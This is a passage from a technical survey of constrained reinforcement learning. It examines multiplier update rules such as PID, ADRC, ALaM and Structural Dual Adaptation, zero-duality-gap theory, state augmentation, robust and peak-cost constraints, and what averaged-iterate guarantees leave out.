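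The equivalence gives proportional-integral control a convergence guarantee. If c is above some threshold, training that starts close enough to a well-behaved local solution converges to it, and the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. The basic rule can fail to converge to some of these solutions. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also confirm that a larger c damps oscillation but can make the problem ill-conditioned. The objective is then much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient methods.

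This guarantee does not cover the Safety Gym experiments, because it assumes one gradient step on the policy for each multiplier update, and Stooke and colleagues made eight passes over every batch. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that the equivalence fails when the policy takes several steps, and they recommend using the augmented Lagrangian directly instead. Even when the theorem applies, it describes only where a run ends up and does not bound the violations during training.

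### A moving target and a disturbance estimate

Zhang and colleagues published ADRC-Lagrangian in January 2026. It is named after active disturbance rejection control, a technique from control engineering, and it changes the PID rule in two ways.

One change replaces the fixed target d with a reference r(t) that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the limit:

r″ = −2c_r r′ − c_r²(r − d).

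The setting c_r controls how fast the reference approaches the limit d. For a run that starts at a steady cost of 60 with a limit of 25 and c_r = 0.1, the reference is about 51 after 10 units of time and 26 after 50. The method allows a shrinking violation at the start so that the penalty does not jump. If a run starts at a steady cost below the limit, the reference rises toward d, so the penalty can start to build before the policy breaks the limit, which the ordinary integral term cannot do.

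The other change is an observer, a running estimate of everything that moves the cost apart from the multiplier, such as noise and the policy's learning. The rule adds this estimate to λ to cancel those effects. Algebraically, the method is a PID rule applied to J_C − r, minus the reference's acceleration r″. Its three gains depend on two chosen numbers, k_ap and k_ad, and on the observer's speed ω, which the algorithm sets from recent changes in cost.

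Zhang and colleagues report that the method cuts the rate of violations by up to 74%, their average size by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%. All three figures match a single comparison with PID control, on a task in which a simulated racing car drives to goals under a cost limit of 25. The share of training episodes over the limit fell from 79.25% to 20.43%, the average excess from 23.88 to 2.50, and the average cost from 46.44 to 15.42. These results come from the best of three values of k_ap. Five runs at the default settings showed a smaller improvement:

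| Racing car, PPO, five runs | Episodes over the limit | Average excess | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic multiplier | 81% | 31.2 | 54.2 |
| PID | 72% | 27.1 | 49.0 |
| ADRC | 47% | 12.3 | 30.1 |

These reductions are still substantial, but the average cost remains above the limit, and the violation rate under ADRC has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across runs.

The PID baseline used the same gains on every task, although PID control is known to need tuning. On a task where the racing car pushes a box, PID broke the limit in 71% of episodes, compared with 58% for the basic multiplier. A tuned PID controller might therefore close part of the gap with ADRC. In some settings, ADRC itself brought little or no benefit. When a car learned to press buttons with DDPG or TD3, two algorithms that reuse old experience, about 99% of episodes exceeded the limit under both PID and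 ADRC. Some of the paper's tables are also inconsistent. The main text's DDPG and TD3 results for the car's pushing task reappear in the appendix as results for its goal task, with the basic and PID labels swapped.

Reducing violations sometimes lowered reward. On a hopping robot with a speed constraint, ADRC reduced the violation rate from 39% to 1% under one policy algorithm, TRPO, but the average reward fell by a quarter. On a swimming robot, ADRC with TRPO improved both safety and reward.

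### A multiplier for every state

The ALaM method (May 2026), from a different Zhang group at Tsinghua University, applies the quadratic penalty to the oscillating multiplier networks described earlier. For a state x, the network outputs λ(x), and F(x) measures the expected discounted future violations from x. In principle F(x) must be zero, but in the experiments the team allowed up to 0.1 to keep the policy from becoming too cautious.

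The policy trains on reward with a quadratic penalty of strength ρ in each state. After every 200 policy steps, the algorithm computes a target for the multiplier,

max{λ(x) + ρF(x), 0},

and trains the network to match it with five small regression steps. The usual method instead shifts the network's weights in whatever direction raises λ(x) in unsafe states. Because all states share the same weights, the actual change in λ(x) can differ greatly from the intended one. Regression gives the network a specific value to match in each sampled state. If the average violation stays high, the algorithm also raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

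Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite similar to Safety Gym, with five runs per task. They used soft actor-critic as the base for all the multiplier methods, which makes the update rules easier to compare. The basic multiplier and an earlier multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method oscillated less but often had lower returns, while ALaM trained stably and achieved high returns. When the team kept the quadratic penalty but updated the multiplier network with the usual gradient step, the oscillation increased, so the regression step accounts for part of the benefit.

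The overall comparison uses only the last 10% of training, so it reflects the final policies more than violations earlier in training. The convergence proof relies on idealized assumptions, namely that the network can represent any multiplier function, that each policy update finds the exact optimum, and that return is concave and future violation convex in the policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that switching to occupancy measures, the usual way to obtain such convexity, is hard to extend to a separate constraint for every state.

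### A penalty without memory

Every method so far keeps a running sum. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops it and calculates a new multiplier from each batch. The method starts from the idea that, for a fixed policy, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian jumps from zero to its largest allowed value as the cost crosses the limit. Engineers call this all-or-nothing switching bang-bang control.

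To get a smooth response, the method picks the λ that minimises

τ log E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − J_C) + λ²/(2β),

where R and C are the discounted reward and cost of a single episode, and τ and β are settings. The function has exactly one minimum in the allowed range. A ternary search finds it by repeatedly discarding a third of the range, and 15 rounds are enough. Unless the minimum is at the edge of the range, it satisfies

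λ = β(J_C + m(λ) − d).

Here m(λ) is an average of episode costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return, R − λC. Costly, high-return episodes, which training would otherwise reinforce, therefore raise the penalty. If all episodes cost the same, the rule simplifies to λ = β(2J_C − d), and the penalty starts when the cost passes half the limit. Unlike an integral rule, this rule can apply a penalty before any violation occurs.

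In the two-action example, this can remove even the first violation. With β = 2, a policy that starts at p = 0 rises to 0.5 and stops there. But β = 2 is the right value only because λ\* is 1. With β = 1 the policy settles at p = 0.75 and exceeds the limit permanently, and with β = 4 it settles at 0.375 and gives up reward. These errors persist because the update has no integral term to correct them. Yu and colleagues prove a matching result for small problems with a tabular policy: the method reaches the exact optimum if β has a value that depends on the optimal multiplier, which is usually unknown. In their general bounds, a larger β tightens the bound on the final violation but loosens the bound on lost reward. Their convergence theorem also requires λ to respond weakly enough to changes in the policy, which favours a small β.

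The experiments measured violations throughout training on two simulated robots, a four-legged Ant and a two-legged Walker2d, with a limit of 25 on a cost for moving too fast. Each method had five runs:

| Robot | Method | Updates over the limit | Average excess over all updates | Average change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Basic multiplier | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.0075 |
| Ant | Structural Dual Adaptation | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.0865 |
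| Walker2d | Basic multiplier | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.0115 |
| Walker2d | Structural Dual Adaptation | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.1154 |

The multiplier changed about ten times as much per update under the new method, so a steady multiplier is not a reliable sign of a safe run. Final rewards on both robots were similar or higher, so the improvement did not come from worse task performance.

Starting the penalty early does not explain the method's whole gain. Yu and colleagues tested a variant whose penalty also starts at half the limit and grows at the same rate when all episodes cost the same, but which does not use the batch's average cost. On Ant, the variant exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates, compared with 6.7% for the full method. On a swimming robot, the variant exceeded it in 74.1% of updates, and the full method still did so in 27.1%.

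These tracking tests did not include PID control. Yu and colleagues compared it with Structural Dual Adaptation on HASARD, using results from near the end of training. In HASARD tasks, the agent sees its surroundings through first-person camera images. Structural Dual Adaptation was the only method to meet the average cost limit in all 18 settings. On one task with a limit of 50, it earned a reward of 19.46 at a cost of 12.80, while PID control earned 8.99 at a cost of 49.79. The PID results came from archived runs, so they do not show how well a PID controller tuned for these tasks would perform.

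### Tuning and guarantees

PID control requires tuning three gains instead of one, plus the smoothing. The proportional gain seems worth the extra tuning because it has a clear mechanism, it reduced violations over a wide range of K_I, and it has a convergence theorem for a simplified version of training. The derivative gain has weaker support because it is more sensitive to noise and the analysis shows it can reduce damping.

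The newer methods are meant to need less tuning, but they still need some. Zhang and colleagues say that choosing ω automatically in ADRC replaces trial and error. On the racing car, however, the violation rate ranged from 20% to 70% as k_ap went from 0.01 to 1, and from 33% to 63% across five values of c_r. Structural Dual Adaptation was less sensitive on Ant, where the final cost stayed below the limit for every β tested, from 0.1 upwards. The two-action example suggests that smaller values, which were not tested, are the dangerous ones.

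Tuning is harder with several constraints. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, point out that the gradients of different costs can cancel, which weakens the policy update, or reinforce one another, which destabilises the multipliers. Results then depend increasingly on the multipliers' starting values and on tuning.

The theorems do not show which method is safest during training. For ADRC, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average violation stays bounded in a simplified model where λ acts directly on the cost's acceleration, but they state that this does not guarantee safety in individual episodes. The results for ALaM and Structural Dual Adaptation assume convexity or a policy stored in a table. None of these theorems bounds the strong violation of a neural network policy while it learns.

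## What does a zero duality gap guarantee, and what does it leave out?

Primal-dual training replaces a constrained problem with a search for the right penalty weight, or multiplier. This works only if the best penalised problem has the same value as the constrained one. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the two values are equal under mild conditions. But a run can find the correct multiplier without producing a policy that solves the constrained problem.

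### The dual problem

Let P\* be the highest return of any policy within the limit. The dual function is the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach for a given multiplier:

g(λ) = max over π of [J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)].

A policy within the limit pays no penalty, and it earns a bonus for any cost it leaves unused, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its return. This means that g(λ) is never below P\*. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these upper bounds,

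D\* = min over λ ≥ 0 of g(λ),

and the duality gap is D\* − P\*.

For each policy, the Lagrangian is a linear function of λ. The dual function g is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex, and any local minimum is also a global minimum. The dual problem also has only one variable per constraint, even if the policy has millions of parameters. But g is hard to compute, because each value requires solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

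In the two-action example, always taking the safe action gives the line 0.5λ, and always taking the risky one gives 1 − 0.5λ. All other policies lie between these lines, so g(λ) = 0.5 + 0.5|λ − 1|. Its lowest point is 0.5, at λ = 1, and the best return within the limit is also 0.5, so the gap is zero.

The duality gap would not be zero if the agent had to choose one action and always take it. The two lines would be the same, so D\* would still be 0.5. But only the safe action meets the limit, so P\* would drop to 0. The gap is zero in the original example because the agent can mix its actions.

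### Why the gap is zero

Paternain and colleagues prove that P\* = D\* when rewards and costs are bounded, Slater's condition holds, and policies may use any distribution over actions in each state. States and actions can be continuous.

Standard duality results don't apply directly because return is not concave in the policy. Suppose an agent enters a corridor with probability u and, once inside, walks to the end with probability v. It earns 1 if it does both, so its expected return is uv. The policy u = v = 0 earns 0 and the policy u = v = 1 earns 1. Averaging their action probabilities gives u = v = ½, which earns ¼, but a concave return would be at least ½.

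The proof avoids this problem by averaging occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. It has four steps.

1. **Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure.** With ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) as the occupancy measure, J(π) is 1/(1 − γ) times the average reward under ρ, and J_C(π) is the same multiple of the average cost.

2. **The set of occupancy measures is convex.** Any weighted average of two occupancy measures belongs to some policy. In a finite problem, this policy chooses action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a)/Σ ρ(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′. In the corridor, averaging the two occupancy measures gives u = ½ and v = 1, because only the second policy ever gets inside. The new policy earns ½, exactly the average of 0 and 1.

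3. **The perturbation function is concave.** Let P(b) be the highest return under a cost limit of b, so that P(d) = P\*. Take the best policies for two limits b₁ and b₂ and average their occupancy measures. The resulting policy earns the average of the two returns, at a cost no higher than the average of b₁ and b₂. The best return at the averaged limit is therefore at least the average of P(b₁) and P(b₂), and the same holds for any other weights.

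4. **Concavity closes the gap.** A concave curve lies on or below its tangent lines. Slater's condition ensures that d is not at the very edge of what policies can achieve, so some line with a finite slope λ\* touches the curve at d, and P(b) ≤ P\* + λ\*(b − d) for every b. The slope is not negative, because a looser limit never lowers the best return. A policy π with cost b has a return of at most P(b), which gives J(π) − λ\*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ P\*. This holds for every policy, so g(λ\*) ≤ P\*. Since g is never below P\*, the two are equal.

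Paternain and colleagues cite the Fenchel–Moreau theorem for the last step. The tangent argument also implies that the multiplier λ\* is the rate at which the best return rises as the limit loosens. In the two-action example, P(b) = b for limits between 0 and 1, so this rate is 1.

### Policies computed by a neural network

A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies ε-universal if, for every policy π, it contains a member whose action probabilities in each state differ from π's by at most ε in total. A small difference in actions can lead the agent to different states, where its behaviour differs further. But Paternain and colleagues show that the two policies' occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total.

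This bound can be loose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it equals 1, which is half the maximum possible difference of 2 between two distributions. Reducing it to 0.01 requires ε = 0.0001.

The resulting theorem compares P\* with D\*_θ, the dual value when the policy must come from the network:

P\* ≥ D\*_θ ≥ P\* − (B₀ + B‖λ\*_ε‖₁) ε/(1 − γ).

Here B₀ bounds the reward, B bounds the costs, and ‖λ\*_ε‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for slightly stricter limits. The multipliers are large when those limits are barely achievable, which makes the bound weak. If no policy can meet the stricter limits, the multipliers are infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

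The factor 1/(1 − γ) is correct for the average return per step, (1 − γ)J. The paper applies it to J itself, but step 1 of the proof introduces a second factor of 1/(1 − γ) there. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step until its first mistake and nothing afterwards, with γ = 0.9. If every policy in the family errs at least 1% of the time, then ε = 0.02 and the best return falls from 10 to about 9.08, a loss of 0.92. The printed bound allows a loss of only 0.2.

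Paternain and colleagues also concede that most networks in use are not universal in the required sense, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action distribution. A bell-shaped distribution over steering angles cannot represent a policy that passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability.

Dual descent trains a policy for the current λ, uses the excess cost to update λ, and repeats. The proof that it converges requires a further strong assumption that, for every λ ≥ 0, the learning algorithm comes within δ of the highest Lagrangian the network can reach. No general theorem ensures this, because the Lagrangian is not concave in the network's parameters. If the assumption holds, the number of updates needed to bring g(λ) close to P\* is inversely proportional to the chosen error tolerance. The remaining error depends on δ, the multiplier's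 step size and the network's approximation error.

The method was tested on a grid where an agent could reach its goal over a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with probability 99%. When a shortest-path algorithm solved each inner problem exactly, the measured gap practically vanished. When a single policy gradient step replaced that algorithm, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. Both versions learned to use the safe bridge. Grouping neighbouring grid cells, so that the policy had to treat them alike, widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy. The plots show the gap, but not how often the agent crossed the unsafe bridge during training.

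### From the right multiplier to the right policy

In the two-action example, every p maximises the Lagrangian at λ = 1, so knowing the correct multiplier is not enough to find the correct policy. The same is true in the left-right example.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues explain why this is common. When the gap is zero, every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at λ\*, but other policies may do so too. For a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian defines an ordinary decision problem, so at least one of its maximisers is deterministic. If the constrained problem has only randomised solutions, that deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ\* without solving the constrained problem. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ\*, that policy is the solution.

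Their main example is a monitoring problem with three locations, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay there or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀. The two minimums can be written as limits on two costs. Each step outside R₁ adds 1 to the first cost, each step outside R₂ adds 1 to the second, and the long-run average of each cost per step must not exceed 2/3.

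The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each location. No policy can do better, because the two constraints leave at most a third of the time for R₀.

With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, and leaving out a constant, the penalised problem pays 1 for a step in R₀, λ₁ for a step in R₁ and λ₂ for a step in R₂. The best behaviour depends on which location pays most:

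| Multipliers | Behaviour that maximises the Lagrangian | Why this fails to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R₀ every second step | R₁ or R₂ gets at most a quarter of the time |
| One is 1 or more, the other is smaller | Avoid the location with the smaller multiplier | That location gets no time |
| Equal and above 1 | Stay in R₁ or R₂ permanently | R₀ gets no time |
| Both exactly 1 | Any behaviour | The solution is one maximiser among all policies |

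The last row solves the dual problem, with g equal to 1/3, the same as P\*. So the gap is zero and the multipliers are correct, but they don't narrow down the choice of policy at all. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that finding the solution among the maximisers can be as hard as solving the original problem. A designer who sets the weights by hand has the same problem, because no fixed weights make the required behaviour the only optimal one.

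One way around the tie is to average over the policies from a whole training run. Another is regularisation, which changes the objective so that each multiplier has a single best policy, as in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026).

### Updating the multiplier during deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues update the multiplier λ after training instead of during it. Their method, state augmentation, gives the policy λ as an input alongside the state. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ, and the policy learns to maximise the Lagrangian for each of them through ordinary reinforcement learning.

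In deployment, the policy no longer changes but λ does. The agent starts with λ = 0 and repeats two steps:

1. Act for T₀ steps with the policy for the current λ.
2. Update each multiplier by the basic rule with step size η, using the average cost over those steps.

The multipliers act as a memory of past shortfalls. In the monitoring problem, λ₁ grows while the agent neglects R₁. Once λ₁ is large enough, the agent goes to R₁ and stays until the shortfall has shrunk. Because λ cannot go below zero, the agent can earn only limited credit for time beyond the requirement.

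The guarantee requires Slater's condition, bounded costs, and unbiased measurements of each policy's long-run cost. Under these assumptions, the average cost over time meets every limit with probability one, so the guarantee applies to each run, not just to the average over many runs. The expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds the difference between a single step's cost and its limit. The measurements may be biased, because each new policy starts wherever the previous one left the agent. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues extend the result to this case with a suitable choice of T₀.

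They ran the method on the monitoring problem for 1,000 periods of 10 steps. In R₁, the policy switched between always leaving and always staying. The agent spent a third of its time in R₁ on average over all periods, but not exactly a third in any of the periods they plot. In a larger test, an agent in a 10-by-10 area had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the four requirements.

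State augmentation also shortens the delay that causes the overshoot in ordinary primal-dual training. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues applied ordinary primal-dual training to the monitoring problem, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 updates, but the policy did not switch until about update 390,000. λ₁ kept growing while the policy relearned its behaviour. A state-augmented policy has already learned the best behaviour for each λ, so it can switch at once, which makes the temporary violations smaller.

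The method still allows violations. In the two-action example, the deployed agent ends up alternating between risky and safe episodes. Its average cost is 0.5, as required, but it exceeds the limit in every second episode for as long as it runs. This behavior suits tasks such as patrolling, where only the weak violation matters. The method also doesn't protect the agent while it learns, because the sampled multipliers must include values near zero, for which the best policy ignores cost.

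### Uncertain dynamics and peak costs

Step 1 of the proof needs a single occupancy measure that determines both return and cost, which robust constrained problems don't have. In these problems, the designer knows only a set of possible models of the environment, requires the policy to meet the cost limit under all of them, and judges its return by the worst case. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) points out that the worst model for the return may differ from the worst model for the cost. When they differ, the Lagrangian combines the return from one environment with the cost from another. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) adds that the set of worst-case occupancy measures need not be convex, so Slater's condition no longer ensures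 a zero duality gap.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states. Stated in terms of cost, it is a machine that earns 1 and wears by 1 in every step it runs. In each running step, the machine tries with probability q to pause for the next step. The attempt fails with a probability that the designer knows only to be between 0.25 and 0.75. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, a machine that never pauses has a return of 2 and a cost of 2, which exceeds the cost limit of 1.9.

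Under any one model, return and cost are the same number. In the worst case for the return, however, attempts to pause mostly succeed, and in the worst case for the cost they mostly fail:

J = 1/(0.5 + 0.1875q),  J_C = 1/(0.5 + 0.0625q).

Meeting the limit requires q to be at least 8/19 (about 0.42), and the best return within the limit is 1.727. The dual value is 1.755, at λ ≈ 2.45, so the gap is about 0.027. Only q = 0 and q = 1 maximise the Lagrangian at this multiplier, so the solution is not among the maximisers, unlike in the original two-action example.

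The formulas come from Ma and colleagues, but the limit is different. Their illustration corresponds to a limit of 1, which no policy can meet, since even a machine that always tries to pause has a worst-case cost of 1.78. The gap of 21/22 they report is therefore not valid, although their formulas do produce a gap at limits that policies can meet. They also note that a primal-dual algorithm may still converge to the optimum when there is a gap.

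The gap closes in this example if the machine picks its policy at random at the start. With probability 0.55 it never pauses, and otherwise it tries to pause at every opportunity, which gives a worst-case cost of 1.9 and a worst-case return of 1.755. Ma and colleagues explain that an earlier proof of strong duality for robust problems relied on this kind of random choice, which changes the set of allowed policies.

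The gap can be much larger when the constraint limits the highest cost in an episode instead of the total. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with known dynamics. At each step the agent either continues, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, or stops for good, for a reward of 4 and no cost. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost must not exceed 0.4. Slater's condition holds because an agent that stops immediately has no cost. A policy that stops with the same probability at every step needs a probability of at least 20% to meet the constraint, which limits its return to about 25.7, while the dual value is 64.8.

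The peak cost depends only on whether the agent ever continues. After one step at a cost of 0.5, further steps do not raise the peak, so stopping later gives up reward without lowering the peak cost. An agent that stops with probability 0.2 at the first step and otherwise never stops has an expected peak cost of exactly 0.4 and a return of 64.8. But it has to remember whether it has already continued, which the policies in the example cannot do.

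Robust constrained problems pose a computational difficulty beyond the duality gap. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm exists for all cases unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard when the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action, an assumption that makes robust problems without constraints tractable. The result overturned an earlier claim of an efficient algorithm for these problems, made by a team that included some of the same researchers.

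### Violations on the way to the optimum

Violations can be large even when every assumption of the theorem holds. Suppose that dual descent solves the two-action example with exact costs, and that each policy is fully optimal for its multiplier. The run starts at λ = 0.001, with a step size of either 0.1 or 0.01:

| Step size | Policies over the limit before λ passes 1 | Strong violation up to then | Largest error in the dual value afterwards |
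|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100 | 0.002 |

After the initial run of violations, every second policy still breaks the limit, because fully trained policies switch between always risky and always safe each time λ crosses 1. The smaller step size gives a more accurate dual value but ten times as much initial violation. The duality gap is zero in both runs because it compares only the optimal values of the primal and dual problems and does not depend on the policies the algorithm tries during training.

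## What does a guarantee on the average of the iterates promise?

The standard convergence theorems bound the cost of the policies produced during training, but only on average over the whole run. Their central argument is short because the multiplier tracks the running total of excess cost.

### Adding up the multiplier updates

The basic rule cuts off negative values of λ, which can only raise the result, so every update satisfies

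λₖ₊₁ ≥ λₖ + K(J_C(πₖ) − d).

Adding up N of these inequalities cancels every multiplier except the first and the last. Since λ is never negative, dividing by KN gives

(1/N) Σ (J_C(πₖ) − d) ≤ λ_end/(KN).

The bound is useful only if λ_end grows more slowly than N. Slater's condition ensures this for dual descent, where every policy is fully trained for its multiplier. The proof compares πₖ with the safe policy π̄, as in the bound on λ\*. Because πₖ does at least as well as π̄ on the Lagrangian, λₖ ≤ (J(πₖ) − J(π̄))/ξ whenever πₖ exceeds the limit. The multiplier can therefore rise only while it is at most R/ξ, where R is the largest difference in return between two policies. If λ starts at zero and every policy's cost is within B of the limit, λ never exceeds R/ξ + KB, so the average excess is at most R/(ξKN) + B/N.

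Squaring the updates before adding them up shows that the average return is at most KB²/2 below the best return within the limit. A larger step size K therefore tightens the bound on cost but loosens the bound on return. With K = 1/√N, both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many updates.

In the earlier two-action run of dual descent with a step size of 0.1, λ is 1.001 after 1,000 updates, and the average cost of the policies so far is 0.51, which is 0.01 above the limit. After 10,000 updates, the average is 0.001 above the limit. But 510 of the first 1,000 policies, and 5,010 of the first 10,000, always take the risky action, which has twice the permitted cost.

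### The rate with one policy step per update

Fully training a policy for every multiplier is expensive, so most methods take a single policy step between multiplier updates. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove a 1/√N rate for an algorithm of this kind that they introduced in 2020. It uses the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. If the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, the update multiplies each action's probability by

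exp(η A(s, a)/(1 − γ))

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here η is the policy's step size, and A(s, a) measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state, counting reward minus λ times cost.

Each such step improves J − λJ_C for the current λ, but the return may fall or the cost may rise. This is why Ding and colleagues analyse averages. With exact gradients, and with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, they obtain

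average loss of return ≤ 7/((1 − γ)²√N),

average excess cost ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√N).

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, but the constants are large. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, the second bound is 60,000/√N, although no policy in such a problem can have a cost above 100. The bound falls to 100 after 360,000 updates and to 1 after 3.6 billion. The theorem describes how the error scales, but it doesn't help in choosing how long a run should be.

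The algorithm caps λ at 2/((1 − γ)ξ), and once λ reaches the cap, further excess no longer raises it, so the proof can't just add up the multiplier updates. Ding and colleagues instead compare the run with a fixed multiplier C equal to the cap, which is at least 2λ\*. They show that the average loss of return plus C times the average excess is at most a small number δ. Breaking the limit by v can raise the best return by at most λ\*v, which is no more than half the penalty Cv. The sum is therefore at least half of C times the average excess, so the average excess is at most 2δ/C.

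The guarantee weakens under more realistic conditions. With exact gradients, the number of updates needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε². If the algorithm estimates its gradients from sampled episodes, the number of episodes needed grows as 1/ε⁴. A policy class that can't represent every policy adds an error that more training doesn't remove.

New work still builds on this method. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) adapts it to language models, with helpfulness as the reward and harmlessness as the constraint. People compare pairs of interactions for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also label single interactions as harmful or harmless, because the multiplier update depends on whether a policy is within the limit, which can't be determined from comparisons alone. The analysis covers policies that have a separate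 parameter for every state and action, and so can represent any choice of action probabilities, but language models don't represent their policies this way.

### Turning the average into a policy

A bound on average cost covers a collection of policies, but a designer usually wants to deploy one. The standard construction is the mixture policy, which picks one of the stored iterates uniformly at random and follows it for a whole episode. Its expected return and cost equal the averages over the run, so the bounds apply to it.

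*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* lists two practical drawbacks. Storing all the iterates takes a lot of memory, and the limit holds only in expectation over the draw of a policy, so the policy drawn may violate it badly. Storing 300 policies is manageable for the small networks of Safety Gym, but 300 copies of a language model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each would take about 4 terabytes.

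A designer who needs only one draw can avoid the storage by choosing an update at random before training and saving only the policy from that update. The other drawback is then at its worst, because the same policy is used in every episode after deployment. In the two-action run of 1,000 updates, there is a 0.51 probability that the saved policy always takes the risky action. Drawing a new policy before each episode spreads the risk over time, but about half of the episodes still use a policy at twice the limit.

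Averaging the network weights generally produces a policy whose cost differs from the average cost of the iterates. Suppose that the corridor from the duality proof has a hazard at its end, which costs 1, so that the expected cost is uv. One policy never enters but would walk to the end if it were inside (u = 0, v = 1). Another always enters and turns back at once (u = 1, v = 0). Both have a cost of 0. Averaging their parameters gives u = v = ½ and a cost of ¼, so the averaged policy is unsafe even though both original policies are safe. Ding and colleagues prove with an example that the set of parameters that satisfy the constraint need not be convex.

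Even with a single state, averaging the parameters of several policies can give a policy whose cost differs from their average cost, because the formula that turns parameters into probabilities is nonlinear. In the two-action example with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), three policies with θ = 6, −1.2 and −1.2 have an average cost of 0.49, just within the limit. The policy with their average parameter, 1.2, has a cost of 0.77, which exceeds the limit.

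Averaging occupancy measures does work, as it did in the duality proof, and here it gives u = ½, v = 0 and a cost of 0. Ding and colleagues use this construction to show that a single policy with the averaged return and cost exists. But building that policy requires knowing how often every iterate visits every state, which is feasible in a small finite problem but rarely with a neural network. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) therefore object that convergence on average gives no direct way to extract an optimal safe policy and does not make learning safe.

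### Error cancellation

The averaged bound controls only the weak violation, so it allows a run to alternate between unsafe and overly safe policies. Efroni and colleagues named this problem error cancellation in 2020. If the two-action agent alternates between p = 0.75 and p = 0.25, then every two episodes its weak violation returns to zero and its strong violation grows by 0.25.

Reward averages out in the same way. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best policy within it, and this extra reward offsets the shortfall of overly cautious policies. An agent that alternates between the two kinds of policy appears to match the optimum on both average reward and average constraint violation, although none of its policies is optimal.

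If costs are never negative, an average within the limit still restricts large violations. Policies that cost at least m times the limit can make up at most a fraction 1/m of the run, because a larger share would push the average over the limit. At most half of the policies can therefore cost at least twice the limit, and at most a tenth can cost at least ten times the limit. There is no comparable restriction on small violations. With a limit of 25, nine policies at 27 and one at 7 average exactly 25, although 90% of them break the limit. The maximum fractions also stay the same as training continues, whereas they would shrink under a slowly growing bound on the strong violation.

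Efroni and colleagues compared two families of algorithms for unknown environments. They could bound the strong violation of methods that solve a linear programme before every episode, but only the weak violation of dual and primal-dual methods, which need less computation. They believe this difference stems from what convex analysis can guarantee about dual gradient descent, and is not just an artefact of their proofs. The two-action example supports this view for the plain method with a fixed step size. Dual descent there keeps switching between always risky and always safe, so no proof could show that its strong violation grows slowly. Proofs that the last policy converges apply to modified algorithms.

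### A simulation of the difference

Müller and colleagues tested in 2024 whether cancellation happens in practice. They generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, whose transition probabilities the algorithms had to learn. They set the constraint against the reward, with a little noise, so that the actions with the highest reward also counted most against the constraint. A constraint drawn independently of the reward would have been too easy to satisfy, because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

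They compared the standard primal-dual method with a regularised version, which adds terms to the Lagrangian that damp the oscillation. They tried six hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and reported the best for each, averaged over five runs.

The standard method kept breaking the limit for as long as the simulation ran. It still did better than the regularised method on the weak measures, but did worse on the strong ones. Its weak loss of reward could even be negative, because its policies on average earned more than the best safe policy by breaking the limit. A standard dual method, which plans a new policy for each multiplier, showed the same pattern.

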